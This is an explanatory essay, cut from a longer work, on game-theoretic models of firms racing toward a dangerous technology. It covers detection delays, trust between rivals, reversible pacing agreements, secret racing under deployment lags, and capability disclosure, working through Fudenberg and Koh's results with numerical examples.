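Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/ω when ω is large. As news becomes instant, the overshoot disappears and the ceiling is restored.

Fudenberg and Koh give the fullest proof in the version of 31 July 2026. The proof starts from a moment above the ceiling when neither firm has heard anything, and compares a firm's two choices. Let P be what each firm would get if both stopped at that moment.

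If the firm stops, it loses at most a share M of P for each year that its rival fails to notice. The rival takes 1/ω years on average to notice, so stopping is worth at least P(1 − M/ω). The rival might already have stopped, but in that case the firm's best choice is to stop at once, so this possibility cannot make the firm more willing to wait.

If the firm continues, the best it can hope for is that when either firm stops, the other stops at the same instant. Until then, it loses at least a share m/e of P for every year that both race, at least over the first 1/(r + M) years. Dividing by e accounts for discounting and danger, which make later losses count for less. A firm that chooses to continue must therefore expect the joint race to end soon, because otherwise it would lose more from the delay than M/ω, the most it could lose by stopping.

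The proof repeats this argument over successive periods of 1/(r + M) years. The chance that nobody stops during a period is at most ω_cap/ω. In the example, a period lasts about nine months. At ω = 100, if disaster has not come first, the chance that both firms are still racing is at most 18% after one period and 3.4% after two. Adding up the expected delay over all the periods gives the larger term of the bound. The 1/ω term is the time the remaining firm takes to hear that the other has stopped.

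In the example, m is 0.25 and M is 1.25, so ω_cap is about 18.3. Proposition 9 therefore limits how late both firms stop only if news of a halt arrives within about 20 days on average. An average delay under 15 years is enough to rule out ruin. For average delays between about 20 days and 15 years, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but the proposition doesn't limit how late.

Even where the bound applies, it is loose. At ω = 100, where the average delay is under four days, it allows an average overshoot of 0.18 years, or about 64 days. At that detection rate, if both firms stop on a known date in equilibrium, they can continue only about four days past the ceiling. Firms might continue longer in other equilibria, but the gap is unsurprising because the proof assumes the worst case at each step. The proof establishes how the overshoot shrinks as news gets faster, but the 64-day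 figure itself has little meaning.

The bound also requires m to be above zero and M to be finite, so it does not cover two of Fudenberg and Koh's other examples. In the market-share example, the hazard grows without limit, so M is infinite. In the example of manufacturers cutting costs, the savings become negligible at high levels, so a rival's progress hardly matters there and m is zero. How far the frontier would pass the ceiling in these two cases is still an open question.

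### Why greater danger calls for less monitoring

Surprisingly, the critical detection rate, ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β), falls as the hazard rises. If the hazard in the example were 2 a year instead of 1, ω̄ would fall from 1/15 to 1/35. Racing forever would then be an equilibrium only if the average delay were at least 35 years.

Greater danger lowers the value of racing more than the value of stopping. A firm that races forever faces the hazard until disaster strikes, while a firm that stops faces it only until its rival learns of the halt, and so may avoid disaster. With an average delay of 15 years, racing forever and stopping first are equally good at the original hazard, each with a value of 1.18. Doubling the hazard cuts the value of racing forever by 54%, to 0.54, but cuts the value of stopping first by only 41%, to 0.69, which makes stopping first the better choice.

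Stronger competition (a higher β) also lowers the detection rate needed to rule out ruin. During the wait after a firm halts, its rival's progress erodes its income faster. But firms that race also lose income faster, and for them the erosion never ends. A larger gain from development (α) and a higher discount rate (r) both raise the required detection rate. The first makes racing more attractive, and the second reduces the value of the safe income that follows a joint halt.

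Doubling the hazard lowers the threshold at which firms are willing to stop first, but this does not make the technology safer. It also leaves less time for news of a halt to reach a rival. If the news takes one year on average, the chance that it arrives before a disaster falls from 50% to 33%.

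## What changes when each doubts that the other would ever stop?

So far, both firms have been rational, and each has been sure that the other is. Slow news could then lead to ruin, but only in one of several equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival is a never-stopping type, which continues whatever happens. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in ruin, even when both firms are rational and would gladly stop together.

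### Where never-stopping types come from

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, used a similar suspicion to explain why a chain store might start price wars that lose it money. The store faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns in turn. When a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Reinhard Selten had argued that a rational store would never fight. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the store shares. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the second-to-last town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

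Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning it gains from the price war itself. An ordinary store then fights early competitors too, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it is not strong. If a competitor gains as much from a shared market as it loses in a price war, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong store is enough to keep competitors out until about ten towns remain. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) similarly conclude in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a price war that is costly on its own can be rational because it deters later competitors.

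In Fudenberg and Koh's version, each firm is independently rational with probability p and otherwise never stops. Trust is the odds ℓ = p/(1 − p), so a 10% chance that the rival is rational means a trust of 0.11, and a 50% chance means a trust of 1. They use the exponential example from the previous section, where the hazard exceeds the proportional gain at every level, so a rational firm always stops as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped. The remaining question is whether a rational firm would stop before hearing any news.

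### Stopping first and stopping together

A firm can stop alone and hope that its rival will stop too once the news arrives. Or both firms can stop on a date that each expects the other to choose, without waiting for news. The table gives firm A's payoffs, in years of current income, when news of a halt takes two years on average to reach the rival (ω = 0.5).

| What A does | B is rational | B never stops |
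|---|---|---|
| Races forever, while B does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stops first and waits for B to notice | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stops on the same date as B | 10 | 0.74 |
| Races past that date until it learns that B has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |

Compared with racing forever, stopping first loses A 0.44 if B never stops and gains it 2.07 if B is rational. A should therefore stop first if the odds that B is rational are at least 0.44/2.07, or 0.211, which is a probability of 17%. In general the required trust is

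ℓ̄ = (V_R − V_S(0)) / (V_S(ω) − V_R),

where V_R and V_S(ω) are the values of racing forever and of stopping first, as before, and V_S(0) is the value of a halt that nobody ever answers. If news is so slow that stopping first is no better than racing even beside a rational rival, no amount of trust is enough.

Stopping together requires less trust because a rational rival stops at the same moment. But it creates a temptation that was harmless when both firms were known to be rational. Instead of stopping on the date, A can go on racing until it has proof that B stopped. If B never stops, A is better off by 0.44, since it hasn't given up its income growth for nothing. If B did stop, A has kept the danger alive by itself, and there is only a one-in-three chance that the news reaches it before the disaster does. A then gets 5.45 instead of 10. Stopping on the date is therefore the better choice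 if the odds are at least 0.44/4.55, or 0.096, a probability of about 9%. Writing V_W(ω) for the value of waiting for proof beside a rival that has stopped, the required trust is

ℓ_J = (V_R − V_S(0)) / (1/r − V_W(ω)), with V_W(ω) = (r + ω) / (r(ω + r + λ − α)).

Both thresholds seem low. A firm would give up the race for a 9% chance that its rival is doing the same. As with the critical detection rate, this is because the high hazard makes racing forever worth little. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, still above the proportional gain of 0.5, a firm that stopped would lose 1.17 instead of 0.44 if its rival did not stop too. To stop first, a firm would then need a 38% chance that its rival is rational. To stop together, each would need a 45% chance. In this example, then, the firms need more trust to stop when the technology is less dangerous.

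### Three zones of trust

When ℓ_J is below ℓ̄, as it is at ω = 0.5 in the original example, the two thresholds divide trust into three zones (Proposition 10 in *Racing to Ruin*).

If trust is below ℓ_J, no rational firm ever stops, and disaster occurs with probability one in every equilibrium. The proof compares stopping now with racing until news arrives, for a firm A that has heard nothing. Stopping now lowers A's payoff by 0.44 if B never stops, and raises it by at most 4.55 if B has already stopped without A knowing. The second figure takes into account that A would probably have heard by now if B had stopped long ago.

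The remaining possibility is that B is rational and still racing. A's gain from stopping then depends on when B would stop on its own, and Fudenberg and Koh show that it is greatest at one of two extremes. The gain is 4.55 if B stops at the same moment as A, and 2.07 if B would never stop without news. So A gains at most 4.55 by stopping now in this case. With odds below 0.096, this gain is too unlikely to make up for the possible loss, so neither firm ever makes a first stop for the other to respond to.

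Between ℓ_J and ℓ̄, ruin and immediate stopping are both equilibria. Each firm will stop at the start if it expects a rational rival to do the same, but if each expects a rational rival to wait for news, neither will stop first. The rational firms can also settle on a later stopping date, since they learn nothing about each other while both are racing. Stopping after two years is also an equilibrium, although there would be an 86% chance of disaster before then.

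Above ℓ̄, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. If neither firm were expected to stop first, A would gain by doing so. Immediate joint stopping is still an equilibrium, but there may be others in which the firms choose at random when to stop and sometimes never do. In any equilibrium, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most

(ℓ̄/ℓ)².

The square arises because the two firms decide independently. Suppose a rational A would, with probability greater than ℓ̄/ℓ, hold out for ever unless it heard of a halt. However long the silence lasted, B would still put the odds that A was rational and ready to stop if B did above ℓ̄. B would then certainly stop eventually, and the race would end. So if both firms might hold out for ever, each must do so with probability at most ℓ̄/ℓ, and the chance that both do is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)².

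### When faster news makes stopping harder

Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival responds sooner. It also reduces the loss from waiting for proof, which undermines stopping on a common date. The next table shows how probable it must be that a rival is rational for each way of stopping to work in the original example.

| Average delay | To stop together | To stop first |
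|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |
| 1 week | 82% | 5% |

Two firms with a trust of 0.09, or a probability of about 8%, can stop together if news takes three years, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If inspectors cut the delay to one year, waiting for proof becomes attractive, but stopping first is still too risky, and every equilibrium leads to ruin. If they cut it to six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Joint stopping fails once the detection rate reaches 0.43, an average delay of 28 months, and stopping first becomes worthwhile at a rate of 1.79, a delay of about seven months.

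Stopping together requires high trust, but this does little harm when each firm learns very quickly that the other has halted. If a halt comes to light within a month, each firm would rather see the other's halt than rely on a set date, but one of them can safely stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that, with instant news, two rational firms can be certain to avoid ruin only if one stops first and the other follows. The harm occurs at intermediate speeds, when news travels fast enough that each firm is tempted to wait for the other, but too slowly for either to stop first safely.

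The 7% in the first row is a minimum. When news takes more than four years on average, a firm is unlikely to get proof, so the more tempting alternative is to stop slightly late. By carrying on, A loses 5 a year in value if B has stopped and gains 0.37 a year if B never stops. These balance at odds of 0.074, a probability of about 7%, whatever the detection rate. Stopping first has a minimum of 4.7%. Even with instant news, no firm will do it if the chance that its rival is rational is lower than that.

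How much this double effect matters depends on whether the firms' doubts are correct. In the example, faster detection can turn possible cooperation into certain ruin only when each firm thinks the other has about a 7% to 12% chance of being rational. If those estimates are accurate, both firms are rational in fewer than 2% of cases, and disaster is almost certain at any detection rate. With a hazard of 0.6, the range is about 34% to 42%, and accurate estimates would mean that both firms are rational in 12% to 18% of cases. The effect is greatest when two rational firms misjudge each other, because the detection rate can then determine whether they stop at once or face certain disaster.

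### One never-stopping firm is enough

The bound of (ℓ̄/ℓ)² leaves out most of the danger because it covers only the case where both firms are rational. Suppose each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, and news takes two years on average. Two rational firms then race forever with a probability of at most 4.4%, but there is only a 25% chance that both are rational. Otherwise, at least one firm never stops, the frontier keeps moving, and disaster is certain. The overall probability of disaster is therefore at least 75% in every equilibrium. A rational firm cannot lower this minimum and can only decide how much income to collect in the meantime.

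This minimum, 1 − p², falls slowly as trust improves. It is 19% when each firm has a 90% chance of being rational and 2% when each has a 99% chance. More firms would raise it. If five firms each had a 90% chance of being rational, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would never stop.

The bound also covers only races that never end, and two rational firms can raise the risk of disaster considerably before they stop. With the same 50% chance and two-year delay, there is an equilibrium in which both race for 18 months and then stop together. Their probability of racing forever is zero, but disaster has a 78% chance of striking within those 18 months, which raises its overall probability from 75% to 94%.

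All these figures assume that each firm's attitude is independent of the other's. Two firms that draw on the same evidence and investors may well have similar attitudes. If they always had the same attitude, the minimum at p = 0.5 would fall from 75% to 50%. A rational firm could also infer from its own attitude that its rival was rational, so the problem of trust would disappear.

### Who counts as irrational?

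Fudenberg and Koh call the type that never stops "crazy", but the model specifies only its behavior. Kreps and Wilson's strong store need not be crazy either. It may have lower costs than its competitors suppose, or an owner who enjoys fighting them.

A developer that never stops may also have ordinary reasons. In the example, a rational firm stops when its rival does because the hazard, 1 a year, exceeds its proportional gain of 0.5. A firm that put the hazard at 0.4 would carry on after seeing its rival stop, and would be right to, given its beliefs. A government that accepted the higher estimate but preferred destruction to second place would also carry on. In the "deadlock" from the discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, both sides are optimistic about the hazard, like the firm that put it at 0.4.

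A developer's reason for not stopping affects what could be done about it. Evidence of danger might persuade an optimist to halt when its rival does, but it would not sway a government that already accepts the danger. An optimist might also stop without being persuaded. In the market-share example, the optimist only had a higher ceiling, so treating it as a developer that would never stop would exaggerate the danger.

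A firm cannot learn much about its rival's motives while both are racing, because a rational firm waiting for news behaves exactly like one that will never stop. A firm may also race without expecting to benefit from success, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found for large markets.

A developer's doubt about what its rival believes can also keep both from stopping. Kreps and Wilson point out that an ordinary store can deter competitors even if all of them know that it is ordinary, as long as they are unsure whether the others know. In a technology race, A may be certain that B is rational but fear that B thinks A would never stop. If B did think so, it would not stop on a common date, and A, expecting this, would not stop either. A can avoid this problem by stopping first, because once B learns that A has stopped, it no longer has to guess what A would do.

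### Does it pay to look stubborn?

In the chain-store game, an ordinary store profits from passing for a tough one. Kreps and Wilson also study a store that repeatedly faces the same competitor, when each is unsure how tough the other is. Even a side that isn't tough then acts as if it were, and the result is a war of attrition. Each round of fighting makes each side more inclined to believe the other is tough, until one gives way or both turn out to be tough.

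Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul found the same kind of imitation in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), a model of two people dividing a sum of money. Each may be stubborn and insist on a fixed share, and rational bargainers imitate stubborn ones. Suppose both demand 60 out of 100 and discount the future at 10% a year. Conceding brings 40 now, while outlasting the other brings 60. Delaying the 40 by a year costs about 4, so a rational bargainer will wait only if the other concedes at a rate of about 20% a year. If each begins with a 10% chance of being stubborn, rational bargainers can hold out for up to 11.5 years.

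Imitating a stubborn player helps in both models because the best response to a stubborn opponent is to give way. The competitor stays out of town, and the bargainer takes the 40. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the best response to a rival that never stops is to keep racing, which is worth 1.18, whereas stopping is worth 0.74. A firm therefore gains nothing by convincing its rival that it will never stop. It wants the rival to stop first, but the rival will do so only if it expects the firm to stop in response.

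A rational firm that holds out can therefore make its rival less willing to stop first. Suppose B starts with a trust of 1 and thinks a rational A would have had an 80% chance of stopping within a year. If A is still racing after a year, B's trust, meaning its odds that A is rational and would answer a halt by stopping too, has fallen to 0.2, just below the 0.211 that B needs to stop first. B may still stop if it thinks A has probably stopped unseen, but the chance that A would follow is no longer reason enough.

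### The choice of types

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any result by choosing the right small doubt, and they warned that game theory provides no basis for choosing one. The same objection applies to Fudenberg and Koh's results, because they allow only one alternative to a rational firm.

Suppose news takes two years on average and each firm thinks its rival has a 10% chance of being rational and a 90% chance of never stopping. Racing forever is then an equilibrium. Now suppose each firm instead gives its rival a 1% chance of being rational, a 9% chance of being so cautious that it stops at the start whatever happens, and the same 90% chance of never stopping. Compared with racing until news arrives, stopping at the start now lowers a rational firm's payoff by 0.44 if the rival never stops, but raises it by 4.55 if the rival is cautious and by 2.07 if the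 rival is rational. The average gain is about 0.04, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, even though each firm now thinks its rival is much less likely to be rational.

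## What if a halt can be reversed?

In Fudenberg and Koh's models so far, a firm that stopped could never start again. Their paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026, lets firms slow down and speed up again. MIT Economics lists a later version from October.

The argument for the ceiling started from the last decision in the game, made by a firm whose rival had stopped for good. It fails if firms can resume, because then no decision is the last. B might stop when A stops and resume a month later, so A can no longer count on a permanently safe income. But each firm can now also threaten to go back to racing if its rival carries on, which it could not do when stopping was permanent.

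Few earlier models could capture this threat. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, points out that models with a fixed, known endpoint cannot show whether the fear of a renewed race would restrain both sides. Models of repeated games can, but they leave out stocks of arms or knowledge that persist from one period to the next, so a side that cheats gains for only one period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cheater keeps its lead until its rival catches up.

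### Speed, safety and danger

Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one and can change it at any time. Safety research raises the safe level of technology at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. There is no hazard while the frontier is at or below the safe level. Once the frontier passes it, the hazard depends on how far above it the frontier is and never falls as that distance grows. Waiting can therefore make a dangerous level of technology safe, which was impossible in the irreversible model.

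A firm at level x whose rival is at level y again earns e^(αx − βy), so α measures the gain from its own progress and β the loss from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms tied at the safe level advance at speed g, the speed at which the safe level rises. If they are tied slightly above the safe level, they pause until it reaches them. A firm that is behind its rival develops at full speed until they are tied.

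Both strategies depend only on the current levels of technology and safety, not on how the firms reached them. An equilibrium in such strategies that contains no empty threats is called a Markov perfect equilibrium.

Suppose both firms start at the safe level with an income of 1. If they pace forever, they face no danger and their incomes grow at g(α − β), so each gets

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever, their incomes grow faster, at α − β, but the frontier pulls away from the safe level and disaster comes sooner or later. The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, hazard:

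R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ_eff).

It is a weighted average of the hazards that racing firms would face. Earlier hazards count for more because later income is discounted and less likely to arrive.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for every level by which the frontier exceeds the safe level. When firms race, that gap grows by half a level in each unit of time, so they face a hazard of 3.2 after one unit. The effective hazard is only 0.9, because the firms discount so heavily that most of the value of racing comes early. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing 1/2.9, or 0.345. The firms therefore value racing only 14% less than pacing, even though pacing is perfectly safe and racing is certain to end in disaster.

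### Three regions

Two cutoffs for the effective hazard determine which strategies are equilibria (Theorem 1 in the paper).

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The cutoffs measure what a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to g. Its own progress falls by 1 − g levels per unit of time, which lowers the growth of its income by (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, the firm avoids (1 − g)β of erosion, so its net loss is only (1 − g)(α − β). Slowing together is worthwhile if the effective hazard exceeds this smaller loss, but slowing alone can be worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds the full (1 − g)α.

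Below the lower cutoff, either firm would abandon an agreement to pace. A firm that races from a tie sets the frontier itself, so the danger is the same as if both raced. Its income is at least as high as in a joint race, because its rival cannot exceed full speed. It can guarantee itself R whatever the rival does, so it will not accept P if P is less than R. In the example, with an effective hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 and pacing is still worth 0.40. Both firms then prefer certain disaster to pacing together, which is the "deadlock" of the first section. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with sufficiently heavy discounting, no subgame-perfect equilibrium avoids the race in this region, even if the firms can base their choices on everything that has happened.

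Above the upper cutoff, a plan to race in every situation fails because it includes a threat that a firm in the lead would not carry out. Suppose the leader is at the safe level and its rival is behind and always races. If the leader paces for a while, its lead shrinks, but it faces no danger until the rival catches up. With an effective hazard of 1.2, racing at once is worth 0.313 per unit of current income, while pacing is worth 0.333 if the rival is too far behind to catch up.

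Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game. At an effective hazard of 0.9, each prefers pacing together to racing together, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. If a firm slows from a tie while its rival keeps racing, the rival sets the frontier, so the danger doesn't fall. If the hazard were a constant 0.9, the firm that slowed would get 0.256 instead of 0.345.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case more favorable to slowing down, where a leader at the safe level is 0.1 levels ahead. If the leader paces, it is safe for the 0.2 units of time that its rival needs to catch up. Its income stays constant during that time, because its own progress adds as much as the rival's takes away. If the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader has to race too, and pacing first is worth 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately. If the rival would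 pace after catching up, pacing first would be worth 0.370.

Whether a firm benefits from slowing down therefore depends on what its rival does after catching up. In the static model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down too if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, by contrast, a rival that follows the racing strategy will not respond to a slowdown, and racing makes sense for it if it expects the other firm to race again.

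Still, being able to resume removes one obstacle to stopping below the ceiling, because a firm that is overtaken doesn't have to stay behind. Pacing from a tie at the safe level is then an equilibrium whenever the firms value pacing at least as much as a permanent race.

### When pacing comes too late

The pacing strategy does not always lead to pacing. If tied firms have already passed the safe level, they can wait for safety to catch up, but they lose growth while they wait and the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the example, waiting is better only if the frontier is less than 0.062 levels above the safe level, which means a wait of less than about an eighth of a unit of time. If the gap is larger, the firms race forever, even if each is certain that the other would cooperate.

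A large head start has a similar effect. A leader at the safe level has to wait for its rival to catch up before both can pace, and a bigger lead means a longer wait and more lost income. With the same constant hazard, a leader more than 0.29 levels ahead prefers to race forever. At a hazard above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safe level would pace however large its lead.

If the hazard rises with distance, a leader already above the safe level may race first and cooperate later. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, it races for a while, then pauses as the rival closes the gap. The two draw level before safety has caught up, so both wait and then pace together. The leader prolongs the danger for a temporary lead, even though it intends to cooperate in the end.

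### The threat of a new race

Under the pacing strategy, if one firm speeds up, its rival matches it at once, so the first firm gains no lead. Both then pause until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a harsher rule, known as a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until either one departs from the strategy, and then both race forever.

The rule works only if racing forever is a sensible response once a firm has broken it. Each level a firm gives up by slowing down reduces the logarithm of its income by α and lowers the accumulated hazard by at most the highest possible hazard divided by 1 − g. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, each level given up would reduce log income by 2 and accumulated hazard by at most 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A firm should therefore race against a rival that races whatever happens, so the threat is credible. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α,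 permanent pacing is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when each firm values it at least as much as racing (Proposition 3).

This result holds for many other forms of income, as long as a firm's own progress always raises its income at a proportional rate of at least α. But pacing can be permanent only if it is at least as good as racing at every level the firms will reach. If a firm would rather race at some future level, it will break the agreement when it gets there.

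The grim trigger is weak because both firms would want to abandon it as soon as it took effect. After a small departure noticed at once, each would still get nearly 0.40 by returning to pacing, but only about 0.345 from the race. If both expect to forgive each other, the threat no longer deters them. The mild response avoids this problem when firms see each other's progress immediately, because catching up is enough to remove the gain from speeding up.

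Firms that can cooperate may also prefer a more dangerous arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing while the other waits, and any departure sets off a permanent race. It exists when the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and the discount rate and the hazard sum to less than α. A firm's income during its own turn then grows faster than discounting and danger reduce its value, so both firms can earn more than they would by pacing. But taking turns pushes the frontier above the safe level, which exposes both firms to disaster.

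The danger in any equilibrium is limited, at least when safety advances at more than half the firms' top speed and the discount rate exceeds α. If A pauses, B can wait for safety to catch up, if necessary, and then keep pace with it. B has a reason to avoid danger because a disaster would destroy its income too, and its caution also protects A. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate a minimum payoff that each firm can secure. An equilibrium with too much danger would leave at least one firm below that minimum, so the probability of disaster by any given date has an upper limit.

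### Building a lead in secret

All these results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm deploys a new capability only after a fixed deployment lag L, and that its rival cannot see the capability until then. Both income and danger depend on deployed technology, so an undeployed system earns nothing and harms nobody.

If one firm secretly switches from pacing to racing, it gains 1 − g levels on its rival per unit of time. The rival notices after a delay L and starts to race too, but by then it is L(1 − g) levels behind. Since neither firm can exceed full speed, the gap then stops growing but never closes.

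Deployed technology during the first L units of time was settled before the firm changed course, so only income after that matters to its decision. Counting from then, and taking the deployed technology's income at that moment as 1, secret racing is worth

B(L) = ∫₀^L e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds,

where Λ is the hazard accumulated in a race. The first integral covers the period when the rival still deploys what it built while pacing. The second covers the race that follows, in which the permanent lead multiplies the firm's income by e^(β(1 − g)L).

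With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other parameters of the example, the exponents are −2.4s in the first integral and −2.9s in the second, and the formula becomes

B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

Pacing is worth 0.40. The two are equal when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives a longest tolerable lag of L* = 1.461/2.4, or about 0.61 units of time.

| Deployment lag | Lead when the rival notices | Value of secret racing |
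|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 |
| The rival never notices | No limit | 0.417 |

At the longest tolerable lag, the secret racer ends up 0.30 levels ahead. Its income is then 36% higher than in a race between equals, which is just enough to make up for the danger.

The longest tolerable lag in years depends on the length of the unit of time, which is not a year. If a unit were 30 years, a discount rate of 3 per unit would equal 10% a year, and the firms could tolerate a lag of up to 18 years. But the hazard would be only 3% a year, and a firm's own progress at full speed would raise its income by less than 7% a year. If everything happened ten times as fast, the longest tolerable lag would be under two years.

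The tolerable lag also shrinks quickly as the technology becomes less dangerous. At a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing is still better than a joint race, but the longest tolerable lag is only 0.09. Below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag. Once the effective hazard reaches 1, pacing can be sustained at any lag, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never noticed (Proposition 4). Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so reducing secrecy makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator.

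This result depends heavily on the hazard being constant. Under the rising hazard of the original example, which has the same effective hazard of 0.9, racing forever beside a rival that never noticed would be worth 0.3998, slightly less than pacing. Secret racing would then not be worthwhile at any lag, because a secret racer gets most of the benefit of its lead late in the race, when a rising hazard is highest.

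The lag is also fixed and known. Suppose instead that income and danger follow development without delay, but the rival discovers a secret race at random, at a constant rate. Pacing could then continue with an average delay of up to about 1.4 units, because a secret racer would always risk immediate discovery. Random delays helped in the irreversible model for a similar reason, although there the rival was learning of a halt rather than a speed-up.

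### What if safety does not keep to its schedule?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the speed of safety research doesn't depend on what the firms do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a pacing firm gives up less growth. If the hazard in the example is a constant 0.9, then of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when g is below 0.1, both are when g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is when g is above 0.55.

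In practice, safety researchers may need advanced systems to study. If a slowdown in development also slowed their work from 0.5 to less than 0.1, pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. But a slowdown might also free staff and computers for safety research. The firms in the model cannot move resources this way, so they never have to decide who should pay for safety work that protects both.

They also agree on what is safe. Suppose instead that B paces 0.1 levels above the level that A considers safe. If A believes in a constant hazard of 0.9 above that level, keeping up with B is worth 0.294 to A and racing is worth 0.345. A would therefore race, even though B believes it is keeping to the agreement. If A believes in the rising hazard, it considers B's level less dangerous. Keeping up is then worth 0.318 and racing 0.291, so A would keep up. Small disagreements are most damaging if people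 expect the danger to jump as soon as the frontier passes the safe level.

With more than two firms, pacing would have to be worthwhile for every firm, including the one with the most to gain from a lead. Each firm would also have to notice when any other sped up.

Finally, each firm in the model is sure that its rival is rational. Doubts about this do less harm when halts are reversible, because a firm can pace, watch its rival and go back to racing if necessary. If it can observe its rival immediately, it loses almost nothing by trying. With a deployment lag of 0.1 and a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that tries pacing gets 0.316 if its rival never stops, compared with 0.345 from racing at once. If the rival paces too, the firm gets 0.400, compared with 0.360 from racing secretly. It should therefore pace if it thinks there is at least a 42% chance that its rival will do the same. The required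 chance falls to 6% at a lag of 0.01 and rises to 71% at a lag of 0.25. A shorter lag helps here because it reduces both the loss from pacing when the rival never stops and the gain from racing secretly when the rival paces, whereas faster detection of a permanent halt could undermine cooperation.

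## Does knowing how far a rival has got make the race safer?

So far, the hidden information has been whether a rival has stopped or secretly sped up. A developer may also not know how capable its rival is. Models of this second kind of ignorance often find that rivals take more risks when they know more about each other.

Most of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets its capability by luck and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. The winner's system works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

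If there is no disaster, the winning team gets 1 and the losers get 1 − η, where η, called enmity, measures how bad it is to lose. When η is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as the disaster. The teams choose once and at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in such a model, one team can't observe another's choice and respond to it.

### When every team knows every capability

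Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. The laggard can win only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)s. It will overtake if s − Δ is greater than (1 − η)s, which means if s is greater than Δ/η. The leader cannot be any safer than that without losing the race, and has no reason to be less safe. It therefore chooses

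s = Δ/η if Δ is less than η, and s = 1 otherwise.

Suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 1.0 and, in the narrow case, the laggard's is 0.9. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the laggard could overtake with a safety just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2. The laggard would then need a safety below 0.1 to overtake, which is worse than the 0.1 it gets by letting the leader win. With the leader's safety at 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%.

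In the wide case the laggard has 0.4. Even if the leader takes every precaution, the laggard could overtake only with a safety below 0.4, but it gets 0.5 by losing. It therefore lets the leader win, and there is no risk of disaster.

### When teams know less

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, but knows only that each rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability x, facing n − 1 others, chooses a safety of x/(1 + η(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. A strong team is probably ahead already, so it can be careful, while a weak team cuts corners to try to catch up.

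With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a capability of 1.0 chooses a safety of 0.67 whether its rival's capability is 0.9 or 0.4, because it cannot see which. The chance of disaster is 33% in both cases. Disclosing capabilities would raise that chance to 80% if the rival is at 0.9 and reduce it to zero if the rival is at 0.4.

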